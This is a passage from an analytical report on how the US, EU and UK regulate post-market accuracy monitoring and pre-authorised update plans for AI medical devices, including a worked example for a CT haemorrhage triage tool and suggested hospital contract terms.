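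None of this applies to medical devices yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to them from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) moved the date to 2 August 2028. A device already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using a locked tool bought in 2026 for years without Article 72 ever applying to it.

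The Omnibus may also narrow which AI Act requirements eventually apply. Khan and Saeed explain that it allows the European Commission, under certain conditions, to limit particular requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Manufacturers could reasonably argue that Articles 83 to 88 already give equivalent protection for monitoring. The Commission's response should depend on how it reads "performance" in device law, because the protection is not equivalent if a manufacturer can satisfy Article 83 without measuring accuracy.

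In December 2025 the Commission proposed a second reform, which would revise the device regulations themselves. It would make periodic safety reports less frequent, give manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report most serious incidents, and remove medical devices from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The proposal has no force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, and they may change it. If they adopted it as written, EU manufacturers would send regulators less information and would lose the clearest legal reason to measure accuracy after sale.

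### United Kingdom: rules in force and reforms the government has accepted

New surveillance regulations took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. They cover devices that manufacturers place on the market or put into service from that date, including devices with a CE mark. (Northern Ireland follows EU device law.) The British rules resemble the EU's. A manufacturer must run a surveillance system under a written plan, report serious incidents within 15 days or sooner, report worrying trends, and write periodic safety reports for devices above class I. Like the EU regulation, the British rules require manufacturers to collect performance data systematically but don't prescribe accuracy tests at hospitals.

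The way devices are classified weakens the British system for software. Many manufacturers have placed their own AI products in class I, where no approved body checks the device and the manufacturer writes a simpler surveillance report. In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that placing products in class I this way limits understanding of their risks and benefits.

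HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's consultation disagreed that the current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% saw a need for more post-market surveillance. Respondents were not a random sample, so the percentages mainly show that dissatisfaction is common among people who follow the subject. The trade association techUK had asked the MHRA to define its expectations on drift monitoring, improper use and triggers for escalation. According to techUK, the Commission found broad agreement that AI systems will increasingly need continuous monitoring, and support for a national system for reporting AI incidents.

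The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) gives the main ones. The Commission recommended that AI devices be monitored continuously in real-world use throughout their working life. It also recommended that new models start under close supervision and be given fuller authorisation once they are shown to be safe and to perform well in practice. The public should be able to look up safety information on a particular device, including adverse incidents.

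To address accuracy loss, the Commission also recommends more regular reporting on how AI devices perform and a process for manufacturers to report degradation and emerging risks. This would improve on event reports because a manufacturer could alert the MHRA to a fall in sensitivity before anyone was harmed. Much depends on whether reporting becomes mandatory, since a manufacturer that voluntarily reports a decline may lose customers to a competitor that never measured its own device's performance.

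The Commission recommends stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including financial penalties for manufacturers that fail to meet legal requirements. Fines would work best alongside a specific duty to measure accuracy, because a regulator can easily show that a manufacturer missed a required accuracy report. It would be much harder to show that a vague surveillance plan was not systematic enough.

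The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out delivery priorities and first steps for each. Acceptance commits ministers politically but does not change what a manufacturer must do this year. New duties and penalties would need legislation, and how far British rules move beyond the EU's will depend on its details.

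On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and regulators work through regulatory problems using real products. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on post-market surveillance and the safe management of AI devices throughout their life. The phase could show what a workable performance report looks like before the government requires one.

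The reforms also assume that hospitals can supply the data. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the charity that did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

### Who must collect what

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Routine accuracy measurement" means repeated comparison with a reference standard while the device is in use.

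| Rules | Who must collect what | How often | Is routine accuracy measurement compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all AI devices | Manufacturer: complaints, feedback, deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Hospital: deaths and serious injuries | As they occur; manufacturers usually have 30 days to report and hospitals 10 working days | No |
| US, section 522 order or device-specific condition | Manufacturer: whatever data the FDA specifies | As the FDA specifies; section 522 orders normally last up to three years | Only if the order or condition requires it |
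| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer: data on quality, performance and safety, clinical follow-up, serious incidents and trends | Continuously, with a report every one or two years above class I; most serious incidents within 15 days | Not expressly; it depends on the manufacturer's plan |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 (from 2 August 2028) | Manufacturer: performance data that show whether the device still meets the Act's requirements | Throughout the device's life, with no fixed interval | In effect yes, but not at every hospital |
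| Great Britain, 2025 regulations | Manufacturer: surveillance data, serious incidents and trends | Continuously, with periodic reports; most serious incidents within 15 days | Not expressly; it depends on the manufacturer's plan |
| UK Commission recommendations (accepted, not yet law) | Manufacturer: regular performance reports | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

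## Which updates can be made without a new authorisation?

In the US, manufacturers can make an update without a new authorisation if it is covered by a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes and the tests for each that the FDA authorises together with the device. If every retraining needed a new authorisation, manufacturers would often leave a declining model in place, because a submission takes months and costs money. Exempting all retraining, however, would soon leave hospitals using a model that no regulator had examined. The EU has passed an exception similar to the PCCP, but it does not yet apply to medical devices. The UK's regulator supports PCCPs, but UK law does not yet provide for them.

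Waiting for a review can do harm. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports that ordinary ("Traditional") 510(k)s for AI devices took a median of 170.5 days from receipt to decision. If the haemorrhage tool's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%, it would leave about 56 more haemorrhages unflagged at the example hospital during that time. Radiologists would still read those scans, but some later than they should. The cost and paperwork of reassessment also often lead manufacturers to leave a model unchanged once it is on the EU market, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

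### When a US device needs a new submission

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. After a 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. Premarket approval is stricter, requiring a supplement for nearly any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer initially decides which changes need a submission, and documents smaller ones in its own quality system. Retraining will often count as significant, because it can alter the result for any patient.

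When a change to a manufacturer's own device needs a new submission, the manufacturer can sometimes use a shorter review, the Special 510(k), if well-established methods exist to evaluate the change. Innolitics counted 12 Special 510(k)s among the 84 AI devices cleared in the second quarter of 2026, with a median of 29 days. Lunit used one to change its mammography model and its outputs, and Imeka used one to extend a brain-imaging product to adolescents. Manufacturers probably use this route for simpler changes, so the same retraining would not necessarily be cleared five or six times faster. But a PCCP saves much less time for a manufacturer that could get a decision in a month.

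### What a PCCP contains

Congress gave predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or supplement for a change that is consistent with its authorised plan. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the changed device does not work as intended.

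FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three-part plan the agency wants to see, and the August 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it will have to persuade reviewers another way.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data of the same kind, accept images from additional scanners, or improve performance in a group of patients already within the device's indicated population. The description also states how often each change will be made and whether software or people will make it. The FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves, though it regards these as more complex and suggests firm limits on how much the model may change.

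The second part, the modification protocol, covers four activities:

- **Data:** how the manufacturer will collect new cases, establish the reference standard, and keep test cases away from the people developing the model
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change and what prompts retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or observed drift
- **Evaluation:** the measures, the statistical tests and the results that a new version must achieve, in comparison with both the original version and the latest one
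- **Release:** how hospitals will receive and learn about the update, how the manufacturer will monitor it, and whether there are criteria for rollback

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect on the device.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device. The manufacturer also had to keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and to show that the new version was non-inferior to the old one in subgroups.

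### A plan entry for the haemorrhage tool

The FDA's examples use letters in place of numbers, but the agency says a finished plan should give specific criteria whenever possible. The entry below, including its numbers, is hypothetical and covers one change. A real entry would be longer.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain the model to reduce false flags. The tool still reads adult head CTs from the listed scanners and still only reorders the reading list. Every hospital gets the same version, at most once a year. |
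| Trigger | 20,000 new labelled scans, or false flags on more than 7% of normal scans at three hospitals |
| Test data | 1,300 scans with a haemorrhage and 5,000 without, less than two years old, from at least five hospitals that supplied no training data. Developers have no access to them. |
| Reference standard | Majority view of three radiologists who do not see the tool's output |
| What may change | The model's parameters and its flagging threshold, but not its design |
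| Overall acceptance test | The data rule out, with 95% confidence, a loss in sensitivity of more than two points against the original and latest versions. Specificity is higher than the latest version's, also with 95% confidence. |
| Subgroup acceptance test | For small bleeds and for each make of scanner, with at least 200 haemorrhages in each group, measured sensitivity is no more than five points below the original version's. |
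| If the version fails | Record the failure and do not release the version |
| Release | Hospitals get the test results 30 days ahead and can keep the old version for three months. |
| Rollback | Withdraw the version if it flags fewer than 85% of the first 300 haemorrhages confirmed in use |
| Main risk | The model could reduce false flags by ignoring small bleeds, which is why the plan tests them separately. |

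This entry commits the manufacturer to a lot of work. The example hospital would need 13 months to confirm 1,300 haemorrhages, so the manufacturer must have agreements with many hospitals before it can use the plan. Even a new version exactly as sensitive as the old one would fail the sensitivity test about one time in five if the two disagree on 8% of haemorrhages.

### Updates for every hospital and updates for one

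A manufacturer can plan to release the same change everywhere or to adapt the device to particular hospitals. If it adapts the device, the FDA wants the plan to explain which local conditions justify a different version and the labelling to describe each site's changes. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition, checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes, and releases the retrained version only at the hospitals concerned.

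Local versions could suit devices whose accuracy depends heavily on the scanner, as in the Swiss mammography study. But they are much harder to test, because 50 hospitals with their own versions would need 50 sets of test patients. One hospital of the example's size needs about two months of cases to rule out a five-point loss in sensitivity. Problems would also be harder to detect after release, because the manufacturer could no longer pool results from hospitals using different versions. For most devices, one model with a few approved thresholds for different scanners would probably be safer than many local models.

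### Changes that fall outside the plan

A PCCP cannot change a device's intended use, and the FDA expects it to make almost no changes to the more detailed indications for use. The table applies the agency's rules and examples to the haemorrhage tool.

| Change | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the screen | The manufacturer documents it |
| Retrain on more scans of the same kind | New submission, unless an authorised plan covers it |
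| Accept scans from another make of CT scanner | New submission, unless an authorised plan covers it |
| Flag skull fractures as well | New submission |
| Use the tool on children when its clearance covers only adults | New submission |
| Send results directly to patients | New submission |

The plan does not cover an unplanned change, even if the change works well. In one FDA example, a manufacturer of software that triages chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes extends it to detect collapsed lungs too. The new function is just as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer still needs a new submission. In another example, retraining unexpectedly enables a patient monitor to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot advertise this ability under its plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

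The manufacturer must also follow the planned method. In the ventilator example, the company needs a new submission if it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, even though the plan lists the change itself. This rule prevents a manufacturer from making a disappointing version pass by choosing an easier standard, but it also leaves plans vulnerable to changes in clinical practice. If clinicians adopt a new definition of sepsis, a manufacturer whose protocol names the old one may have to go back to the FDA. Changing the plan also normally requires a new submission.

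### When a new version fails its test

If a new version misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. However, Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, points out that the final guidance applies this rule only to an "unresolvable failure". If the manufacturer investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, it may test again.

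Retesting is reasonable when, say, a damaged file has corrupted half the test scans. But the manufacturer investigates its own failure, and repeated attempts make a bad version more likely to pass. A version that is two percentage points less sensitive has about a 5% chance of passing the haemorrhage tool's sensitivity test against one earlier version. With a second attempt on new patients, the chance rises to nearly 10%. A plan should therefore limit the number of retests and require the manufacturer to keep all the results.

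If a manufacturer released a significant change outside the plan, the device would generally become "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. The agency can do this only if it learns of the change, and it does not routinely see the test results before a release. The manufacturer keeps them in its own records.

### How many devices have a plan

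Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, but the share is growing. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for only 43, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). IntuitionLabs' figures put the share at about 10% for 2025 alone. Innolitics found references to a plan for 12 of the 86 AI devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026, or 14%, though one of those plans dated from an earlier clearance. The 12 include Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, which outlines and measures possible bleeding on head CTs.

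*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that most of the changes planned for 34 radiology devices involved retraining, compatibility with more equipment, or refinement of the algorithm. None of the public summaries gave a level of drift that would prompt retraining. The full plans may contain one, but a hospital cannot tell from the summary whether its manufacturer has promised to act when accuracy falls or only has permission to do so.

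Other details are often missing too. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of public summaries listed the planned changes, 83% described the protocol and 74% described how the manufacturer would notify users. Of those with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to labelling or instructions, and only 30% included direct correspondence. Radiologists are unlikely to reread the instructions for software they already use, so hospitals should ask for a purchase contract that requires direct notice of changes.

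Hospitals can look a device up in the FDA's public database, which has a field for PCCPs. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) for Annalise Enterprise, a Harrison.ai triage product cleared in March 2026, has "No" in that field. The radiology review found that the database and the individual summaries disagreed for nine of the 34 devices, so it is safer to read the summary or ask the manufacturer.

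Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and conclude that manufacturers face barriers nobody has yet identified. One likely barrier is that a manufacturer must add its first plan through a full submission rather than a Special 510(k), which makes a plan unattractive for a company that expects to make only one or two changes. Manufacturers may also find it hard to predict what they will want to change. The FDA authorised few plans for AI devices before late 2023, so many products on the market are older than the option.

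### European Union: two laws and two tests

EU device law currently has no express equivalent of the PCCP. A manufacturer that plans an important change informs its notified body, which may have to assess the device again before release. Khan and Saeed point out that official guidance explains what a "significant change" is only for devices still on sale under certificates from before the current regulation. For newer devices, whether a change is significant depends on the manufacturer's quality system and its notified body, so two manufacturers could get different answers about similar retraining.

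Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the manufacturer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the device's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a learning system do not count if the manufacturer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

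Under this exception, as under a PCCP, an outside body sees the planned changes before the manufacturer makes them. But Khan and Saeed note that the Act does not specify how much detail the manufacturer must give. One notified body might accept a paragraph about periodic retraining, while another might ask for test data, acceptance limits and a release procedure, as the FDA does. The paragraph would be almost useless, because almost any new model would fit it. Khan and Saeed treat the PCCP as the most developed example to draw on, and notified bodies could adopt its structure without waiting for new law.

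The exception also applies only to the AI Act. A notified body could accept that a planned retraining is not a substantial modification and still have to review it as a significant change under device law. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would reduce this problem by bringing PCCPs into the device regulations, but it is not yet law. Some manufacturers may delay a useful retraining so that products already on the market by August 2028 stay outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

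### United Kingdom: support without a legal basis

The MHRA supports predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) and published joint principles for them with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023, but the UK's device regulations do not yet provide for them. The National Commission on AI regulation discussed them in March 2026. MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) record that members asked what performance data regulators could see under a plan, and whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology. Members agreed on the need to consider how to build post-market surveillance into PCCPs, so that evidence accumulates as a system changes. The government has since accepted the Commission's final recommendations, but PCCPs will have no legal force until it changes the regulations.

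The most detailed British discussion took place on 11 February 2026, when the MHRA's AI Airlock programme brought together people from industry, clinical practice, regulation and academia. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports their views and states that they are not MHRA policy. Participants tried out a draft flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant, which has three stages:

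1. Does the change alter the intended purpose, including the patients, users or setting?
2. What changes in the product or model, and how does this affect performance and the way people use the device?
3. What is the effect on risk, and what regulatory response would be proportionate?

Participants doubted that the size of a technical change shows how much it matters. Moving a decimal point on the screen is easy to program but could lead a doctor to misread a risk. Many also considered a change significant if it moved a device from professionals to lay users or reduced human oversight of its output. They thought a PCCP should exclude any change that the manufacturer cannot monitor adequately.

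Participants disagreed about new patient populations. Most accepted that moving from adults to children would probably need reassessment, but a manufacturer whose stated intended purpose covers "all patients" could argue that no group is new. Some thought a plan might cover an extension to another group if the validation method stayed the same. Requiring reassessment seems better to me where the original study had few or no patients from that group, because a broad statement of purpose is no evidence of accuracy. If every patient in the haemorrhage tool's validation study was over 40, a children's hospital could learn very little from its authorisation for "all patients".

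### Can poor results in use set off a planned update?

The workshop also left unclear where surveillance ends and planned change begins. Surveillance shows what happens while a device is in use, while a PCCP sets out how the manufacturer may make changes it has anticipated. Participants wanted to know whether performance falling below a set level could trigger an update under the plan without a new submission. They saw value in linking surveillance to PCCPs, but the workshop report notes that PCCPs are not generally intended as a response to device failures.

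The FDA's guidance is clearer here because it lists observed drift as a possible trigger for retraining. Still, drift is hard to distinguish from failure. If the haemorrhage tool raises more false flags after several hospitals buy new scanners, the manufacturer could call this drift and retrain the tool, or call it a fault and report it. If patients are at risk, it should both retrain the tool and report the problem. A plan could also state when updates must stop, for example after an unexplained serious incident.

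DeepX AI's Dermosight helps clinicians decide which skin lesions seen in pharmacies might be cancer. Participants were concerned that UK datasets contain too few images of darker skin, which could make the model less accurate for those patients even if its average accuracy is good. DeepX proposed a plan, agreed in advance, for retraining the model as suitable data became available, possibly including images from other countries or synthetic ones. Participants supported in principle the use of planned retraining to close such gaps, but warned that synthetic images can amplify bias. Regulators have not settled whether synthetic images or images from other countries are acceptable.

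Such a plan would be useful, but it should not let the manufacturer sell the device for patients on whom nobody has tested it. The manufacturer could first limit the intended population, or state the uncertainty prominently, and then extend the population through a new submission. Synthetic images may help train the model, but the acceptance test should use real patients with darker skin whose lesions have been biopsied, since a model could do well on synthetic lesions that differ from real ones in ways nobody has noticed.

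Eye2Gene is a research tool that uses retinal scans and genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases. There are too few patients to test it in the usual way, and its developers expect to add genes as scientists link more of them to disease. Participants could not settle whether each addition changes the intended use, or whether a plan could list future genes. If only ten patients with a newly added gene were available and the tool correctly identified nine, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Participants therefore wanted a standard of evidence realistic for rare diseases.

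A fixed test set of patients becomes less representative as the tool covers more genes, but replacing it removes the agreed point of comparison. A manufacturer could keep the old set, add a second one for the new genes, and run every version on both.

### When do many small changes make a new device?

Participants in the workshop strongly agreed that regulators need to consider cumulative change. Several updates, each too small to need reassessment, could together alter a device's accuracy or how much clinicians rely on it. Small losses can add up over successive updates under a PCCP, as described earlier for tests of new versions. Participants wanted each plan to specify how the manufacturer will track successive updates and when their combined effect requires a fresh review, but did not agree on where that threshold should be.

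The FDA's rules give some protection against this. The impact assessment must cover the combined effect of all planned changes, and the manufacturer should test each version against the original. Under section 515C, a company that bases a new 510(k) on a device with a PCCP must compare its product with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. This stops a competitor from relying on changes that the FDA has not reviewed. A company can use the updated version for comparison once that version has gone through a later clearance.

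Even if each update is compared with both the original and the latest version, a tool can gradually lose improvements made since the original, so a plan should add a comparison with the best version so far. The FDA's guidance also sets no expiry date for a plan and no limit on the number of updates. A full review after a fixed period, perhaps three years, would catch gradual changes in use and workflow that accuracy tests do not measure.

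### Faster repair or evidence nobody has seen?

Supporters of PCCPs argue that patients benefit when manufacturers can improve a device without waiting for a new authorisation. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, reviews could delay improvements to software that learns from use. A plan also requires the manufacturer to set acceptance limits before it knows how the new version performs, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

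The objection to PCCPs is that the FDA authorises a change before the evidence for it exists. The FDA examines the method and the limits, but only the manufacturer sees before release whether the new version meets them. The agency doesn't intend to review the adequacy of these changes in later submissions, as long as they followed the plan. There is some reason for concern, because manufacturers run the performance tests themselves, and the FDA cited problems with such tests when it refused Harrison.ai's petition.

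How much an FDA reviewer would add by reading the test results before an update is released depends on the change. A reviewer would add little if the manufacturer retrains the same model on the same kind of scan and tests it on 1,300 haemorrhages with fixed limits. A reviewer could add much more where the results need interpretation, as with a new population, a local version tested on few patients, or a reference standard on which experts disagree. The FDA should be much more reluctant to authorise plans for such changes.

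PCCPs also cannot be used to fix problems that nobody foresaw. A general entry for retraining may cover many kinds of drift, but not a new type of input or a new use of the output. Nobody appears to have compared devices updated under a plan with devices updated through new submissions, so it is unknown whether plans lead to faster fixes or to the release of more bad versions.

The FDA could answer part of the objection without slowing releases. It already recommends that manufacturers update the labelling with the device's current performance and the data behind each change. It could make this a condition of every plan and require manufacturers to publish failed tests as well. A hospital could then compare the manufacturer's results with those of its own acceptance test before switching to the new version.

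## Who should own the process, and may a hospital adjust the device itself?

An authorised change plan determines which updates a manufacturer may release, but somebody still has to notice when the device needs an update. Manufacturers, hospitals, independent bodies and regulators each have only part of what is needed to do this. Most of the formal duties fall on the manufacturer, but a hospital that changes a device can become responsible for them, possibly without realising it.

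"Owning" the process can mean having to answer for it if nobody does it, or doing the work itself, which involves collecting the scans and counting the errors. The party that ought to be accountable doesn't need the staff to do the work. For example, a hospital could be accountable for an audit that an outside registry carries out.

### The manufacturer or the hospital?

Normally, only the manufacturer can change the model. It already has a legal duty of post-market surveillance, and it can compare the device's performance across hospitals. Some respondents to the UK National Commission's call for evidence, which received 761 responses, wanted manufacturers to be liable for harm because they develop the system and maintain its performance (MHRA, 2026).

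The American Hospital Association takes a similar position on monitoring. In its comments to the FDA, it suggested that manufacturers could submit detailed post-market monitoring plans, which might also speed up clearance. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association wanted the closest monitoring for the riskiest devices and warned against creating an entirely new regulatory structure. Its members would do much of the monitoring if manufacturers did not, so the association has an interest in who is responsible for it.

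Some manufacturers want to own the process. Harrison.ai offered to run its own monitoring plans in return for an exemption from the 510(k) process. Accurx, a British health software company, says it audits a random sample of notes every month and uses the problems it finds to improve its product, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*.

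A company can fairly easily reread text that its own software generated. But to check the haemorrhage tool, its maker would have to find out which patients really had a haemorrhage, and that information is in hospital records. The maker would also be judging its own product, which is partly why the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition.

Hospitals hold the data on patient outcomes, and they can stop using a tool within minutes. Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that doctors should be at the centre of monitoring because they can detect subtle errors and local failures that automated checks miss. They want doctors to be able to give feedback during routine work, alongside automated data collection and dashboards.

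Their article is a commentary and doesn't test how well doctors detect a decline. With the haemorrhage tool, a decline would be hard for individual doctors to notice. If ten radiologists share the example hospital's 100 haemorrhages a month equally and sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, each goes from seeing about one missed haemorrhage a month to about two. Even with an unchanged tool, each would see two or more in about one month in four. Doctors are well placed to report strange errors, but someone has to total the ordinary ones across all the radiologists to detect a decline.

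The main objection to making hospitals responsible is that many can't do the work. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that small, rural and safety-net hospitals (those that treat many poor or uninsured patients) may lack the staff and technology, and the American College of Radiology has pointed out that nobody pays US radiology providers for this work. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems deploy AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. Hospitals also can't repair the model, so a hospital that finds a fault still depends on the manufacturer to fix it.

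### Registries, laboratories and regulators

A registry collects and compares results from many hospitals, so it can detect a local failure that doesn't show up in a manufacturer's totals. The American College of Radiology, which runs one, wanted participation to be a condition of the exemption that Harrison.ai sought. Suppose 50 hospitals each confirm 100 haemorrhages a month, and the registry queries any hospital where the tool misses 20 or more. If sensitivity were 90% at every hospital, chance alone would trigger about one query every ten months across the whole group. A hospital where sensitivity had fallen to 80% would be queried in about half of all months.

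But the registry depends on hospitals to send it confirmed diagnoses, so they still have to do most of the reading, though not the analysis. It also needs steady funding, and it can't switch off a device. An assurance laboratory, which tests products on its own collection of cases, needs less from hospitals. It could show that a new version is worse than the old one, but it wouldn't know if one hospital had bought a different scanner.

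Certification bodies are another kind of third party. The Joint Commission's leaders say its AI certificate should work for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). The certificate covers the hospital's governance, so a certified hospital could still be using an inaccurate tool.

Only regulators can force a manufacturer to act at every hospital at once, but they have few outcome data and limited resources for surveillance. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to improve adverse event reports so that they capture unstable algorithms and differences between the training data and real patients. That would help the FDA interpret reported problems but not find problems that people overlook.

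Heavier regulation could also change which products hospitals can buy. *Beyond the Algorithm*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that the FDA's life-cycle approach favours suppliers that are ready for regulation and speeds up market consolidation. That is a drawback, but patients may not be worse off if a small company leaves the market because it can't afford to measure its product's accuracy after sale.

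### The UK's shared-responsibility model

HTN reports that the National Commission proposed a shared-responsibility model rather than a single owner, with distinct responsibilities for manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and other bodies. HSSIB, England's patient-safety investigator, supports this in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*, saying that managing the safety of AI is not the responsibility of any one organisation.

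If five parties share responsibility for a task, it may not get done. In March 2026, lawyers, doctors' defence organisations, regulators and NHS bodies met at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, to discuss liability. They described responsibility for monitoring performance and overseeing updates as already fragmented, and said that liability often falls on clinicians who have little say in how a product is designed or installed.

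One industry respondent to the call for evidence proposed a better rule, dividing responsibility "based on who controls what across the AI lifecycle". Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal claims, also wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best control or reduce the risk. Under this rule, the manufacturer would be responsible for the haemorrhage tool's model and the hospital for the scanner settings. The rule works less well for drift, because the hospital controls the new scanner but the manufacturer controls the model that performs poorly on its images.

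The Commission's proposals include an AI readiness toolkit, which providers could use to check whether they can deploy a product safely. The full plan for carrying out its recommendations is due by spring 2027, according to *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026). Until then, the model doesn't specify what a particular hospital must do.

### What the law already requires of hospitals

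Hospitals have fewer duties than manufacturers, but they do have some.

| Rules | What the hospital must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the device, monitor it, report risks and serious incidents, keep its logs for at least six months | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| DCB0160 (England and Wales) | Manage clinical risks when installing, using, changing and retiring health software, under a named clinical safety officer | In force |
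| US device reporting rule | Report deaths and serious injuries, and keep written procedures and records | In force |

Article 26 of the AI Act requires hospitals to monitor the device "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the manufacturer's instructions largely determine how much monitoring a hospital must do. The hospital has to compare the device's results with radiologists' reports every quarter if the instructions call for it, but if they only require users to report unusual behaviour, it could comply without ever measuring sensitivity.

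Article 26 is firmer on two other points. A hospital must suspend its use of a device and inform the manufacturer and the authorities if it has reason to think the device presents a risk, even when used as instructed. A hospital that controls the input data must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the device's intended purpose. This should cover a scanner set to produce sharper images than the manufacturer specified. Like the manufacturer's duties, these duties may never apply to devices already on the market by August 2028.

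The DCB0160 standard applies now. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies*, last reviewed in January 2023, tells organisations to monitor continuously for drift and to help the manufacturer with its surveillance. It describes monitoring as a legal requirement of the standard. DCB0160 is a method for managing hazards, so it sets no sample size or accuracy limit. A hospital could list "the tool misses a haemorrhage" as a hazard, name the radiologist's own reading as the safeguard, and do nothing more.

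The US reporting rule covers harm that has already happened, and it doesn't apply to doctors' offices. US hospitals also have duties outside device law. HIT Consultant (2025) notes that the Office for Civil Rights enforces rules against algorithmic discrimination in federally funded health programmes, and that Medicare can influence the use of AI through its conditions for participating hospitals. A hospital that learns its tool misses more disease in one ethnic group therefore has a legal reason to act even if no patient has been harmed.

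### What a contract can add

The purchase contract can settle much of what the law leaves open. The UK Commission recommends that contracts set out both parties' risk controls and regulatory commitments, partly so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden after installation. The commentary *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) reports that US guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI also places demands on suppliers, including for validation information.

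The example hospital might ask for these terms:

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Data | The hospital can export every output with its time, score and software version. The manufacturer may use the hospital's cases for surveillance, but needs a separate agreement to train on them. |
| Notice | 30 days' notice of a new version, with test results for each make of scanner; same-day notice of a safety fault |
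| Performance | The tool flags at least 85% of 300 consecutive confirmed haemorrhages on the scanners that the contract lists |
| Refusal and rollback | The hospital may refuse a new version, or return to the old one, for three months unless the old version is unsafe |
| Remedy | The manufacturer starts investigating within ten working days of a breach. Fees stop while the tool is suspended, and the hospital may leave after two breaches. |
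| Cost | The manufacturer pays for local retesting after its own updates, and the hospital pays after changing its own equipment |

The contract's performance term, like a monitoring limit, needs to cover enough cases that a sound tool rarely breaches it by chance. The example hospital takes a quarter to confirm 300 haemorrhages. Over that many, a tool that is still 90% sensitive would score below 85% by chance less than 1% of the time, while a tool at 80% would do so about 98% of the time. If the contract applied the same limit to each month's 100 haemorrhages, the 90% tool would breach it about once every two years, and the manufacturer would reasonably refuse to sign.

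The contract term on data is probably the most valuable, but hospitals tend to neglect it. Without a record of each output and version, nobody can do the audit that would show a breach. The term on cost also matters, because the quarterly audit alone takes about 33 hours of a radiologist's time a year. A manufacturer that pays for the audit will probably raise its price to recover the money, but the hospital can then at least see the cost when it compares products.

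A contract can't remove either party's statutory duties, and a company's promise to cover claims is useful only if the company can pay them. A national purchasing body or a group of hospitals could insist on standard terms on behalf of small hospitals with little bargaining power, which would also suit manufacturers better than different terms for every customer.

### When does an adjustment make the hospital a manufacturer?

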